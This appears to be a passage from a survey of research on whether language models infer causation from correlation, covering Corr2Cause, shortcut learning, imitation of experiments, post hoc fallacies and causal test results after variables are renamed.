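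If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z. In the film example, the graph was X ← F → Y. Once we know whether the film is one of the director's (F), knowing the director's name (X) doesn't help us predict the verdict (Y) any better.

Colliders behave differently, because knowing a common effect makes its independent causes correlate. For example, a flat battery and an empty fuel tank can each stop a car from starting, and we can suppose that they occur independently. If a car won't start, learning that its tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

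Corr2Cause assumes faithfulness, which means variables are independent only where d-separation requires it. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independencies. This happens when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between variables that aren't linked. Correlations can't distinguish equivalent graphs, so a causal claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph that fits the stated correlations.

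One item says that A correlates with C, that B correlates with C, and that A is independent of B. It then claims that A directly causes C. We can solve it as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. Remove the link A–B, because A and B are independent. This leaves A–C–B.
3. Decide which way the arrows point. If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, the path between A and B would be open and they would correlate. They don't, so C must be a collider.
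4. The only graph that fits is A → C ← B. A directly causes C in this graph, so the claim is valid.

These steps come from the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs from data. A small change to the item reverses the answer. If A and B correlate but are independent given C, three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C in only one of them, so the claim that A causes C is invalid. Only three of the dataset's 90 three-variable items are valid. Their claims are that A causes C, that B causes C, and that A and B have a common effect, and all three follow from the graph A → C ← B.

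The whole dataset contains 207,972 items, of which 18.57% are valid. About 96% of the training items have six variables, and none have two or three. The correlations and independencies in a typical item take up more than 400 tokens.

### Scores after rewording and renaming

A model that always answers no gets about 85% of the test items right. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of valid claims that it accepts):

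F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "no" scores 0 out of 100, and always answering "yes" scores about 26. The paper's results for each type of claim imply that about a third of the claims about common effects are valid, compared with 7% to 18% for the other types. A rule that accepts every claim about a common effect and rejects all others would therefore score about 34 without using any correlations. None of the 17 models tested without fine-tuning scored higher than 33.38, and GPT-4 scored 29.08.

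Fine-tuning greatly raised the scores. Jin and colleagues then altered the test items in two ways. In the paraphrased test, they reworded only the causal claim, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects". In the renamed test, they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the correct answers. Models marked MNLI had already been fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset.

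| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.10 | 65.05 | 60.20 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |

GPT2-Large had the largest drop after renaming, at 62.30 points. The paper's text gives 39.29 points as the largest drop after paraphrasing, for RoBERTa-Large MNLI, but its table shows a drop of 40.68 for LLaMA2-7B. Original scores did not predict robustness well. All 17 fine-tuned models scored between 52 and 68 on the paraphrased test, although their original scores ranged from 69 to 95.

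After renaming, GPT2-Large scored 31.99, no better than the rule based on the type of claim, so its score is no evidence that it still used the correlations. RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored 67.87, twice as high as that rule, so it kept some ability to infer causes from correlations even when the letters changed.

### Other explanations for the drop

The paper's appendix on spurious correlations lists the phrases of up to four words that best predict the answer. The top ten, which include "a cause for", "A causes something" and "for D but", all predict "no". They all come from claims about indirect causes, such as "A causes something else which causes B", which are rarely valid. But knowing how often each type of claim is valid would still leave a model far below 94. To reach 94, a model must also use the correlations stated in the item or recognise the item, so its dependence on wording must be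 more complicated than a link between a phrase and an answer.

The published scores come from an early version of the dataset, in which some items appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so models may have recognised some test items. Jin and colleagues expect that removing the duplicates would barely change the results. But a model that had memorised any of these items would lose that advantage on altered versions of them.

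Renaming also introduces unfamiliar symbols, because the training items use only the letters A to F as variable names and the renamed items use U to Z. A model might have learned a procedure that works on any letters it has seen as variable names, and still fail on the new ones. The paraphrased test keeps the original letters, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain the drop there. A pretrained model is also unlikely to find the word "affects" difficult.

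Alphabetical order may also have been a cue. When Jin and colleagues generated the graphs, they numbered the variables and allowed arrows only from lower numbers to higher ones. If the letters follow this numbering, as they do in the item about A, B and C, the cause in a valid claim always comes before the effect in the alphabet. Reversing the alphabet would always put the cause after the effect. Renaming A through F as U through Z in the same order would introduce equally unfamiliar letters but keep this cue, so comparing the two versions would show how much the unfamiliar letters and the reversed order each contribute.

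The drop also varied by type of claim. These are RoBERTa-Large MNLI's scores on the renamed test:

| Claim | Original F1 | Renamed F1 | Renamed recall | Renamed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directly causes B | 96.18 | 74.80 | 70.77% | 91.73% |
| A causes B indirectly | 93.94 | 45.45 | 30.30% | 93.60% |
| B causes A indirectly | 96.55 | 29.41 | 17.86% | 93.60% |
| A and B have a common effect | 92.19 | 70.70 | 66.90% | 82.04% |
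| A and B have a common cause | 98.67 | 70.42 | 67.57% | 94.37% |

The percentages imply that the model accepted only 10 of 33 valid claims that A causes B indirectly, and 5 of 28 that B causes A indirectly. Because few claims of these two types are valid, its accuracy on them fell by only about five or six points, while its F1 fell by half or more. The model rarely accepted an invalid claim of either type. It seems to have answered no when unsure, and the phrases in these claims, which renaming left unchanged, are also associated with that answer. This pattern is consistent with a model that relies on a cue when unfamiliar letters disrupt its usual way of processing the correlations.

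Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, tested five language models that had not been fine-tuned on Corr2Cause. They gave the models eight questions in sequence, each covering part of the PC algorithm, with worked examples. Performance didn't drop when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording. This suggests that the fine-tuned models failed on altered items because of their training, not because the altered text was inherently harder. The comparison can't show what the fine-tuned models had learned, since it involved different models.

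### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested two later models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning. With a single prompt that named the steps of the PC algorithm and asked for a yes or no answer, OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 66.28 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57. The scores rose to 83.83 and 79.83 when each of four steps had its own prompt and its result was passed to the next.

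The separate prompts also showed where the models went wrong. Both linked the right variables and found the colliders almost perfectly, but they made most of their errors later, when they had to work out the remaining arrows and decide whether the claim was true in every graph that fit. Because the prompts supplied the method, the scores mostly measure how well the models carried it out, not whether they would have chosen it themselves.

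An analysis of an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, found that it may use the number of independence statements as a cue when removing links between variables. One statement that two variables are independent, or independent given some others, is enough to remove the link between them. But in about 100 items where the model made at least one mistake, it often removed a link only when there were several such statements. Pairs that it classified correctly had an average of 4.13 statements, compared with 2.86 for pairs that it got wrong.

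Models that answer more directly do much worse. In *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had an F1 score of 32.71 when the prompt asked only for yes or no, and 48.26 when the model first had to write down a graph of the correlations. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B scored 34.5, apparently on the same scale. All of these models are small or fairly old, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may well score higher.

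### Training on the rules of causality

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*. They trained small networks (67 million parameters) only on examples of transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A training example might read "X causes Y. Y causes Z. Does X cause Z? Yes." The networks had no pretraining, so they couldn't have learned the rule elsewhere.

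The training data had about 175,000 examples with chains of three to six variables. Each variable had a random name of one to three characters. One version of the data contained only forward chains, such as X → Y → Z. Another combined 132,000 forward chains with 42,000 chains in which each arrow had a 50% chance of pointing backwards, as in X → Y ← Z.

Vashishtha and colleagues then tested the networks on longer chains, reversed chains, branching graphs and names of eight to ten characters. They also compared different position encodings, which give a network each token's position in the text. The table compares networks without a position encoding, a network with rotary encoding, a common type, and GPT-4 without examples in its prompt. Guessing scores 50%.

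| Test | Forward chains only, no encoding | Mixed chains, no encoding | Mixed chains, rotary | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 87% | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Chain with random directions, 15 variables | 53% | 73% | 71% | 86% |
| Fully reversed chain, 6 variables | 13% | 91% | 98% | 92% |
| Branching graph, 12 variables | not reported | 64% | 68% | 86% |
| Forward chain with long names, 9 variables | 93% | 69% | 48% | 100% |

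The network trained only on forward chains did well on longer chains and on new names, but it scored 13% on reversed chains. It had probably learned a shortcut based on the order in which the names first appear. In a forward chain, every cause appears before its effects, so this order always gives the right answer. A reversed chain reads "Y causes X. Z causes Y." Z causes X, but X appears first, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

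The shortcut still works for the two variables in the first sentence of a reversed chain. If the questions covered all pairs equally, a network using only this shortcut would answer 1 in n(n − 1)/2 correctly on chains of n variables, or 33%, 17%, 10% and 7% for chains of three to six. The network actually scored 41%, 24%, 18% and 13%, which is close to this pattern. A model can therefore pass tests with longer chains and new names without having learned transitivity.

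Networks trained on mixed chains couldn't rely on this shortcut, and they did much better on reversed chains. But their training data may have included such chains. According to an appendix to the paper, it contained no fully reversed chains, but according to the main text, a similar mixed dataset contained about 12,000. Reversing each arrow at random should produce some. The longer chains and branching graphs are better evidence, because the training data contained neither. Accuracy on them was well above chance but fell as the graphs grew. With the rotary encoding, for example, it fell from 88% on branching graphs with five variables to 68% on those with twelve.

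Some networks still did poorly on new names. The rotary network trained on mixed chains scored 51% on chains of just three variables when the names were long. A rotary network trained on forward chains scored 90% on the same test, so the rotary encoding alone doesn't explain the failure. The paper gives one score for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

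Vashishtha and colleagues also trained networks on d-separation, which is harder because chains, forks and colliders follow different rules. The small rotary network scored 70% on branching graphs of five variables but only 52% on graphs of twelve. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 80% and 67%, respectively. Before fine-tuning, it had performed at chance.

The paper then tests fine-tuned Llama models on Corr2Cause, which none of them had trained on. Training on transitivity raised the F1 score from 18 to 37, but training on d-separation raised it only to 20. The paper presents the score of 37 as a success, and it is higher than GPT-4's 29. But a model could score 34 on the original test set by accepting every claim about a common effect, so 37 is weak evidence that the model inferred causes from correlations.

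### Which differences in the training data matter?

The networks trained on transitivity generalized to some changes that the models trained on Corr2Cause did not. One likely reason is that each name in the transitivity data was a random string that meant nothing outside its own example. Corr2Cause reuses the letters A to F throughout, so a model can learn associations with particular letters, such as "for D". Nobody in these experiments trained the same network on both fixed and random names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

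The evidence for the effect of mixing arrow directions is better. The networks trained on forward chains and on mixed chains had the same architecture and about the same number of examples, and only the mixed data broke the link between order and causation. More variety did not always help, though. On forward chains of 15 variables, the network without a position encoding scored 87% after training on forward chains and 66% after training on mixed ones.

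Corr2Cause problems are also harder than transitivity problems. A transitivity problem gives the model every arrow to follow, while a Corr2Cause problem gives only correlations. The model has to reconstruct the arrows from these and then check the claim against every graph that fits. This added difficulty may make a shortcut more likely, as with SimpleLogic's longer deductions.

The small networks also had a less demanding test. Their training and test data used the same wording, "X causes Y" and "Does X cause Y?". Paraphrasing lowered the scores of every model fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, but the small networks were never tested on paraphrases, and their vocabulary was too small to allow it.

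Dai and colleagues directly tested whether more varied training data helps. They generated 66,603 examples covering 18 types of causal question, each expressed in symbols, code or ordinary language. The examples included worked solutions as well as answers, so the model could learn from the steps. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on them raised its score on Corr2Cause, which wasn't in the training data, from 32.3 to 47.7. Training on an earlier, narrower dataset raised it to 39.4.

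Dai and colleagues also found that a simpler calculation gave the right answer to 57.9% of their questions about interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). A model could take this shortcut, for instance, by using P(Y | X = x) in place of P(Y | do(X = x)) when nothing in the graph made the two differ. The researchers reduced the share of such questions to 37.9%. Training on the same number of examples without this change lowered accuracy on their own test by only 1.7 points, so removing some of the easy questions helped much less than widening the range of questions did.

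## Learning causes from text about events and experiments

Corr2Cause items list every variable and rule out hidden ones. Ordinary text mostly reports what happened and often omits the common causes of the correlations in it. According to one argument, a model trained only to predict such text will mistake correlations for effects, however much training text it has.

The film studio that advertised mostly its weak films made a profit on 50% of the advertised films and 68% of the others. Suppose a second studio has the same mix of films but advertises 20 of its weak ones and 80 of its strong ones, and makes a profit on 80% of the advertised films and 32% of the others. If trade reports mention neither a film's quality nor its studio, and three quarters of them concern the first studio, the predictions with the lowest error are 57.5% for advertised films and 59% for the rest. These figures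 are wrong for both studios. More reports in the same proportions would make the estimates more precise but no closer to either studio's figures. Training on reports from both studios doesn't fix this, because the text doesn't identify the studio.

The problem gets worse if somebody uses the model to make decisions. The difference between 57.5% and 59% suggests that advertising does slight harm, although it helps both weak and strong films. A model that treats such a correlation as an effect is causally confused. Its predictions may look fine until somebody acts on them, because that changes which films get advertised.

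One reply is that text also contains explanations and accounts of experiments. People learn most of their science by reading about other people's experiments, and a model might do the same. A weaker reply is that a network can often guess what the text leaves out. For example, a report of delays or reshoots may suggest that a film is weak. Such guesses would improve the network's predictions, but guessing a hidden variable's value doesn't by itself show what changing another variable would do.

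### Learning to experiment by imitation

Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, has argued that a system can learn only associations by optimising any property of observed data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how far this limit applies to a network that learns from records of someone else's experiments.

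Each record involved five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph. An expert program intervened on each variable in turn, setting it to 4 or −4 and observing what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict the expert's actions. It had no pretraining and received numbers instead of text.

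The training graphs had 1,277 different structures. D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly, although the two could correlate through a common cause. In the test, the network chose its own interventions on graphs where D was the strongest influence on E, and it still earned close to the maximum reward.

Simpler strategies can also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with four of them. Two relied on correlations between the variables. The third repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the goal variable. The fourth repeated the intervention that had changed the goal variable most, but reversed the intervention's sign if the variable had fallen. The network's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched those of any simpler strategy.

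This is possible because the expert's experiments follow a fixed routine that works on any graph of this kind. A network that copies the routine collects the information it needs about a new graph, so it doesn't need to have seen the new causal link before. It then has to choose an action based on the results, which it can also learn to do from examples.

The network also learned to adapt the routine. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert experimented only on those. The network did the same for sets of variables it had never seen marked together.

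The network did much worse when the researchers removed the experiments or let it only observe the variables, though observing was better than doing neither. It also needed varied training graphs. With 428 structures it generalised less well to the new link, and with 195 it did poorly and overfitted.

In a harder task, the network saw images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, and received a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these attributes. It had to find out which attribute mattered by changing objects and seeing what earned a reward. Here too, networks learned much better if they also had to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment.

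Explanations could also determine which rule a network learned when the rewards fitted several. In one training set, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so three rules fitted equally well. In later tests, a different object was unique in each property. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and networks trained on explanations about another property chose by that property. Explanations in the training data can therefore keep a network from learning a shortcut even when the data contain no counterexamples to it.

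The researchers then gave a text version of this game to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. Its prompt contained four example games whose hidden rules involved only two of the three properties. The model could generalise to rules involving the third property only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. For each condition, the researchers had chosen the best of ten prompts by testing them on games with the two familiar properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than how it would usually behave.

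These results are consistent with the theorem that observations alone can't generally determine what an intervention would do, because the training records contained interventions and the network could make its own during the test. Data are passive when the learner doesn't choose the actions, but they are observational only if nobody intervened. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. They acknowledge that their graphs were small and had no cycles, and they expect learners that choose their own actions during training to develop more robust strategies.

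Zečević and colleagues, who call language models "causal parrots", could accept most of this because the expert's routine was in the training data. But the network did more than recite causal facts, since it applied the routine to a link that the data never contained.

### Inferring causes from the order of events

Most text is more likely to describe the order of events, what would have happened otherwise, or where things happened than to describe an experiment step by step. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on these three kinds of statement and tested whether it inferred causes correctly.

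The researchers generated a causal graph of 100 fictional events, named "event1", "event2" and so on, so the model couldn't have read about them in pretraining. They then wrote 40,000 short passages that were consistent with the graph but didn't state any causes, and used 36,000 of them for fine-tuning. A passage might state that event40 happened before event28. In the test, the model had to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "neither causes the other". The prompt didn't repeat the passages, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in fine-tuning.

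The first experiment used only statements about which event came first. One copy of the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on statements that always named the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y", and another on statements that always named it second, as in "Y followed X". The table shows how often each copy chose "X causes Y" when X really was a cause of Y.

| Wording in fine-tuning | Test wording like "X causes Y" | Test wording like "Y is caused by X" |
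|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model accepted causal claims that mentioned the events in the same order as the fine-tuning data, and almost never accepted claims that reversed the order. The scores were nearly the same for non-causal statements such as "X is related to Y". The copy trained on "X preceded Y" scored 98.14% when the order matched and 0.92% when it was reversed. When the test mixed both wordings, this copy chose the right cause 23.14% of the time, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

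The failure may be partly one of recall. Each option's score was the probability that the model gave to the last event number in the sentence. A model trained on text where Y's number often follows X's can easily continue "X causes" with Y, but may be unable to continue "Y is caused by" with X. Other researchers have found that models fine-tuned on facts stated in one direction often can't produce them in the other, a failure known as the "reversal curse". On this reading, the model mainly learned which number tends to come next, rather than forming a wrong belief about causes.

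Larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, had the same problem. Changing the data worked better than increasing model size. Putting just 10% of the statements in the opposite order narrowed the gap between the two test wordings, much as a few counterexamples weakened some shortcuts in grammar and language inference.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that pretraining encourages the habit. They took 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and counted how often each cause and effect appeared close together in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The cause came first in 60.77% of cases. This is only a mild tendency, and Llama 2's actual training text isn't public. The extreme scores probably come mainly from the fine-tuning data, where the order never varied.

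The researchers next fine-tuned the model on data with the two orders mixed, and tested four kinds of inference.

| Statement in fine-tuning | Conclusion to draw | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y does not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | neither causes the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Y would not have happened without X | X causes Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
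| Y would have happened without X | X does not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The second rule is debatable, since a phone call can start a quarrel in another city, but the model learned something from both time and place. It learned little from the counterfactual statements. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 causal links. Guessing on a set that size would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so 28.70% can't be distinguished from guessing. Larger models did better than chance when Y would have happened without X, but not when Y depended on X.

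The format of the counterfactuals may have made them harder for the model to use. Each was a question, such as "if event76 did not happen, and event84 has no other causes, would event84 happen?", followed by "yes" or "no", so both events came before the only word that distinguished a cause from a non-cause. The model may have learned to answer the questions without connecting the answers to sentences like "event76 causes event84". The results don't show whether it could answer the original questions.

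Mixing the orders revealed another error, the post hoc fallacy, in which the model tended to conclude that X caused Y simply because X happened first. Models of all three sizes did this more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the rate rose from the smallest model to the largest. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to choose only between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", it chose the first 71.29% of the time.

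Finally, the researchers added explicit statements to the fine-tuning data for some pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" or "event6 does not cause event8". The model then learned that coming first isn't enough to make an event a cause, and it chose "neither" more often than "X causes Y" for the other causal pairs, which had no such statements.

However, every pair in these last tests was a real cause and effect in the hidden graph. The conclusion "X causes Y" was therefore true but unjustified, and the repaired model's "neither" was false. The test didn't offer the correct response, which was that the order of events isn't enough to determine the answer. A test on events that follow one another without a causal link would show how often the fallacy produces false answers.

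Language models can confuse order with cause even without fine-tuning. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) tested whether language models could identify which events in a story caused others. They did well when the story presented events in causal order, but relied heavily on that order. They also used general knowledge instead of the details of the story. Their answers were more reliable when they were asked to write out the causal graph first, so at least some of the errors came from how they approached the question.

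### Associating facts that have no causal link

A model can also overgeneralise from facts that merely occur together. Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that several people live in France and speak French, and that Raul lives in France. If it then infers that Raul speaks French, most people would call that sensible. But if it also learns that those people all code in Java, it may say that Raul does too. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same process produces both answers.

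Researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictional people. Each dataset paired five facts of one type, such as cities, with five of another, such as languages. They trained each model on both facts for 20% of the people and only the first fact for the rest, then tested it on the missing facts. One dataset matched cities with the languages spoken there, and another shuffled the languages, so that Paris might go with Japanese. Three more paired countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music.

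The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model always ranked it first. A model that could only narrow the answer down to the five languages, for example, and ranked those five first in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and real language | City and shuffled language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
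| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models were nearly perfect on real languages. They also learned many of the arbitrary links, with ranks below 1 in half of the 20 cases, even though each link might have only four people as examples. But the results varied a lot, and in three cases the rank was no better than 2. Qwen did worst on shuffled languages, perhaps because it already associated the cities with their real languages.

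The comparison doesn't isolate causation. Real languages have a causal link to cities, but they were also familiar from the models' pretraining data, and Huang and colleagues think this familiarity explains the better scores. A fairer comparison would need causal and arbitrary links that are all new to the models. It is also debatable whether "Raul codes in Java" is an error given the training data. If every resident of France in the data codes in Java, a person who knew nothing else about programming might draw the same conclusion. We call it a hallucination because we know that countries don't determine programming languages, but the fine-tuning data doesn't include that fact.

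To explain why training produces these associations, Huang and colleagues analysed a network with a single attention layer. Its score for an answer is the sum of two entries in a matrix W, one for the person and one for the type of question. In a transformer, W is the product of two smaller matrices, W = W_O W_V^⊤. The researchers compared a network that learned these two factors separately with one that learned W directly. Both networks can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one that learned the factors separately gave the expected answers for the missing facts.

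The difference arises because gradient descent tends towards different solutions in the two cases. Learning W directly favours the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) among those that separate right answers from wrong ones by a given margin. Learning the factors favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which tends to be low when rows or columns repeat one another.

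A simplified example with two people shows the effect. The model knows that Alice lives in France and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in France. The entry x for Raul and Java is free:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| lives in France | 1 | 1 |
| codes in Java | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so the network learns nothing about Raul and Java. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, where Raul's column matches Alice's. The network that learns two factors therefore fills in the missing fact, although no training example required it to.

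In the full model, the expected answer beats each wrong one by a margin of at least min(√(m_train/m_test), 1), where m_train is the number of people per group with both facts in the training data and m_test is the number with only one. If 20% of people have both facts in the training data, this bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, half the margin required on the training facts. The bound doesn't depend on what the facts are about, so it is the same for languages as for Java.

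The proof covers only this one-layer network with simplified attention, and the two-factor version also assumes fixed attention. Large models have many layers and extensive pretraining, which may help or hinder an association, as the uneven results for the five models suggest. The analysis still shows that a network can associate facts in this way without any knowledge of causes.

### When observations and experiments disagree

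Text can state information directly, as in "smoking causes cancer", or convey it through a table of cases. Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, tested whether fine-tuning on such tables changes a model's answers to direct questions. Their experiments suggest that larger models connect the two forms better than smaller ones. But to learn about causes from records, a model must also treat records of experiments differently from records of events that were only observed.

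Xun (2026, *Evidence-Type Competition*) studied this using problems in which the two kinds of record point to opposite answers. Xun trained small networks, most with 25.7 million parameters, from scratch on numerical records. The experiments therefore do not test fine-tuned language models, but they let the experimenter control everything the network sees.

Each problem describes an artificial world with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, a hidden variable Z raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y:

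X = 0.9 · A · tanh(Z) + noise

Y = −0.9 · B · tanh(Z) + C · tanh(X) + noise

A, B and C are the strengths of the three effects, and tanh is a function that flattens out for large values. The effect of Z is strong enough to make X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raises Y. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, as in the example of the studio with its weak films.

If Z is hidden, observing X and Y can't reveal whether raising X raises or lowers Y. A simpler pair of worlds shows why. Let Z be a standard normal variable, and let X = Z + noise with variance 1 in both worlds. In the first, Y = X − 3Z + noise with variance 0.5. In the second, Y = −0.5X + noise with variance 5, and Z has no effect on Y. In the first world, the expected value of Z given X is X/2, so the expected value of Y given X is X − 1.5X = −0.5X. The variance of Y given X is 9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5. Both match the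 second world. If the noise is normal too, the two worlds produce the same distribution of X and Y, so no method can tell them apart from observations of X and Y alone. Yet raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 0.5 in the second.

Xun trained one network on problems with only observational records, one on interventional records that gave the values of all the variables after someone had set X, and one on a mixture of the two. Each network then predicted Y for five values of X set by intervention. A line fitted to the five predictions counted as correct if it sloped in the right direction by more than 0.05, and as flat if it sloped by less than 0.05 in either direction.

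| Records in the problem | Correct direction | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Mixed | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

Observational records don't determine the answer, so the low score with them doesn't show poor reasoning. The mixed case is better evidence about the network's reasoning, because it had interventional records but still often followed the correlation. In a separate experiment with observational records, increasing the share of interventional examples in training made the predicted slopes steeper but didn't make their direction more accurate.

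Some reversals are to be expected even from a perfect method. Each interventional record contains one noisy value of Y, so a line through a few of them can slope the wrong way by chance. If the estimated slope in a world has a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong sign is

Φ(−|b|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging the predictions from n independent sets of records divides σ by √n. In Xun's simulation, a perfect interpolator got the sign wrong 26% of the time with one set, 17% with two, 12% with four and 9% with eight. If all worlds had the same b/σ, eight sets would have lowered the error from 26% to about 3%. The smaller improvement makes sense if some worlds have such weak effects that averaging helps them little.

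All the scores in the table use eight sets, so chance would produce about 4.5 reversals in 50 worlds. The network with interventional records had four, no more than expected by chance. Nineteen reversals in the mixed case would be extremely unlikely by chance.

Erasing the observational records at test time seemed to restore the mixed network's performance. It then got 7 of 9 worlds right, and its average slope rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true slope. Doubling the interventional records didn't help. A larger test covered 33 worlds in which the network gave usable answers under every condition. It got 16 right with the real observational records, 20 with those records scrambled to destroy their correlations, and 25 with all their values set to zero. Xun concludes that the network had learned to use interventional records, but that observational records in the same problem suppressed this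 ability.

The true effect was positive in every test world, as it was in training, so a network that always predicted a positive effect would have scored 50 out of 50. Removing misleading records might therefore have caused the network to default to a positive answer instead of using the interventional records.

Xun found evidence of such a default by testing the networks on worlds from CLadder, an existing set of causal problems that includes negative effects. Of 27 worlds with a negative effect, the network trained on interventional records got the direction wrong in 24, and the mixed network in 25. Xun then retrained both kinds of network on worlds where the effect was equally likely to be positive or negative. On worlds like those in training, the average slope with only interventional records was 0.74 times the true slope, so this network had learned to infer the direction from the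 evidence. With mixed records the ratio was −0.06, so the network had learned almost nothing about the effect and had little hidden ability for the observational records to suppress. On CLadder, even the retrained network with only interventional records still tended to give positive answers, though its predictions partly followed the true effects.

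## Whether a failed test means the model lacks the information

A model that gets an altered question wrong may lack a fact that the alteration removed, may never have learned to solve such problems, or may have everything it needs and fail to use it. Xun first suspected the last of these in the small networks trained on mixed records. The same question arises when language models' accuracy falls after somebody renames the variables, as it did for models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause.

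### Causal questions without the names

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, measured the lexical gap of 14 language models on three sets of causal questions, without fine-tuning the models on any of them. The main set, CLadder, has about 10,000 yes/no questions, each generated from a causal graph with stated probabilities. The questions are observational, about quantities such as P(Y | X = x), interventional, about P(Y | do(X = x)), or counterfactual. Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with placeholders and left the numbers alone. One interventional item looks like this in both forms:

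| Part of the item | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| For people who do not drink coffee | "the probability of ringing alarm is 42%" | "the probability of ringing X1 is 42%" |
| For people who drink coffee | "the probability of ringing alarm is 66%" | "the probability of ringing X1 is 66%" |
| Question | "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" | "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" |

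The correct answer to both forms of the question is yes. Qwen2.5-14B answered yes to the first with almost complete confidence and no to the second with a probability of 0.55.

CRASS has 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if an event had gone differently. e-CARE has questions about which cause or effect of an event is more plausible. Neither set includes a list of variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun.

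| Questions | Models | Original names | Placeholders | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, observational | 5 small | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| CLadder, interventional | 5 small | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| CLadder, counterfactual | 5 small | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |
| CLadder, interventional | 9 large | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 4 small | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27.0 |
| CRASS | 9 large | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
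| e-CARE | 4 small | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11.1 |
| e-CARE | 9 large | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 |

The small models have 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and the large ones at least 70 billion. Yu and Zhou left one small model out of the CRASS and e-CARE averages because it chose the same option every time.

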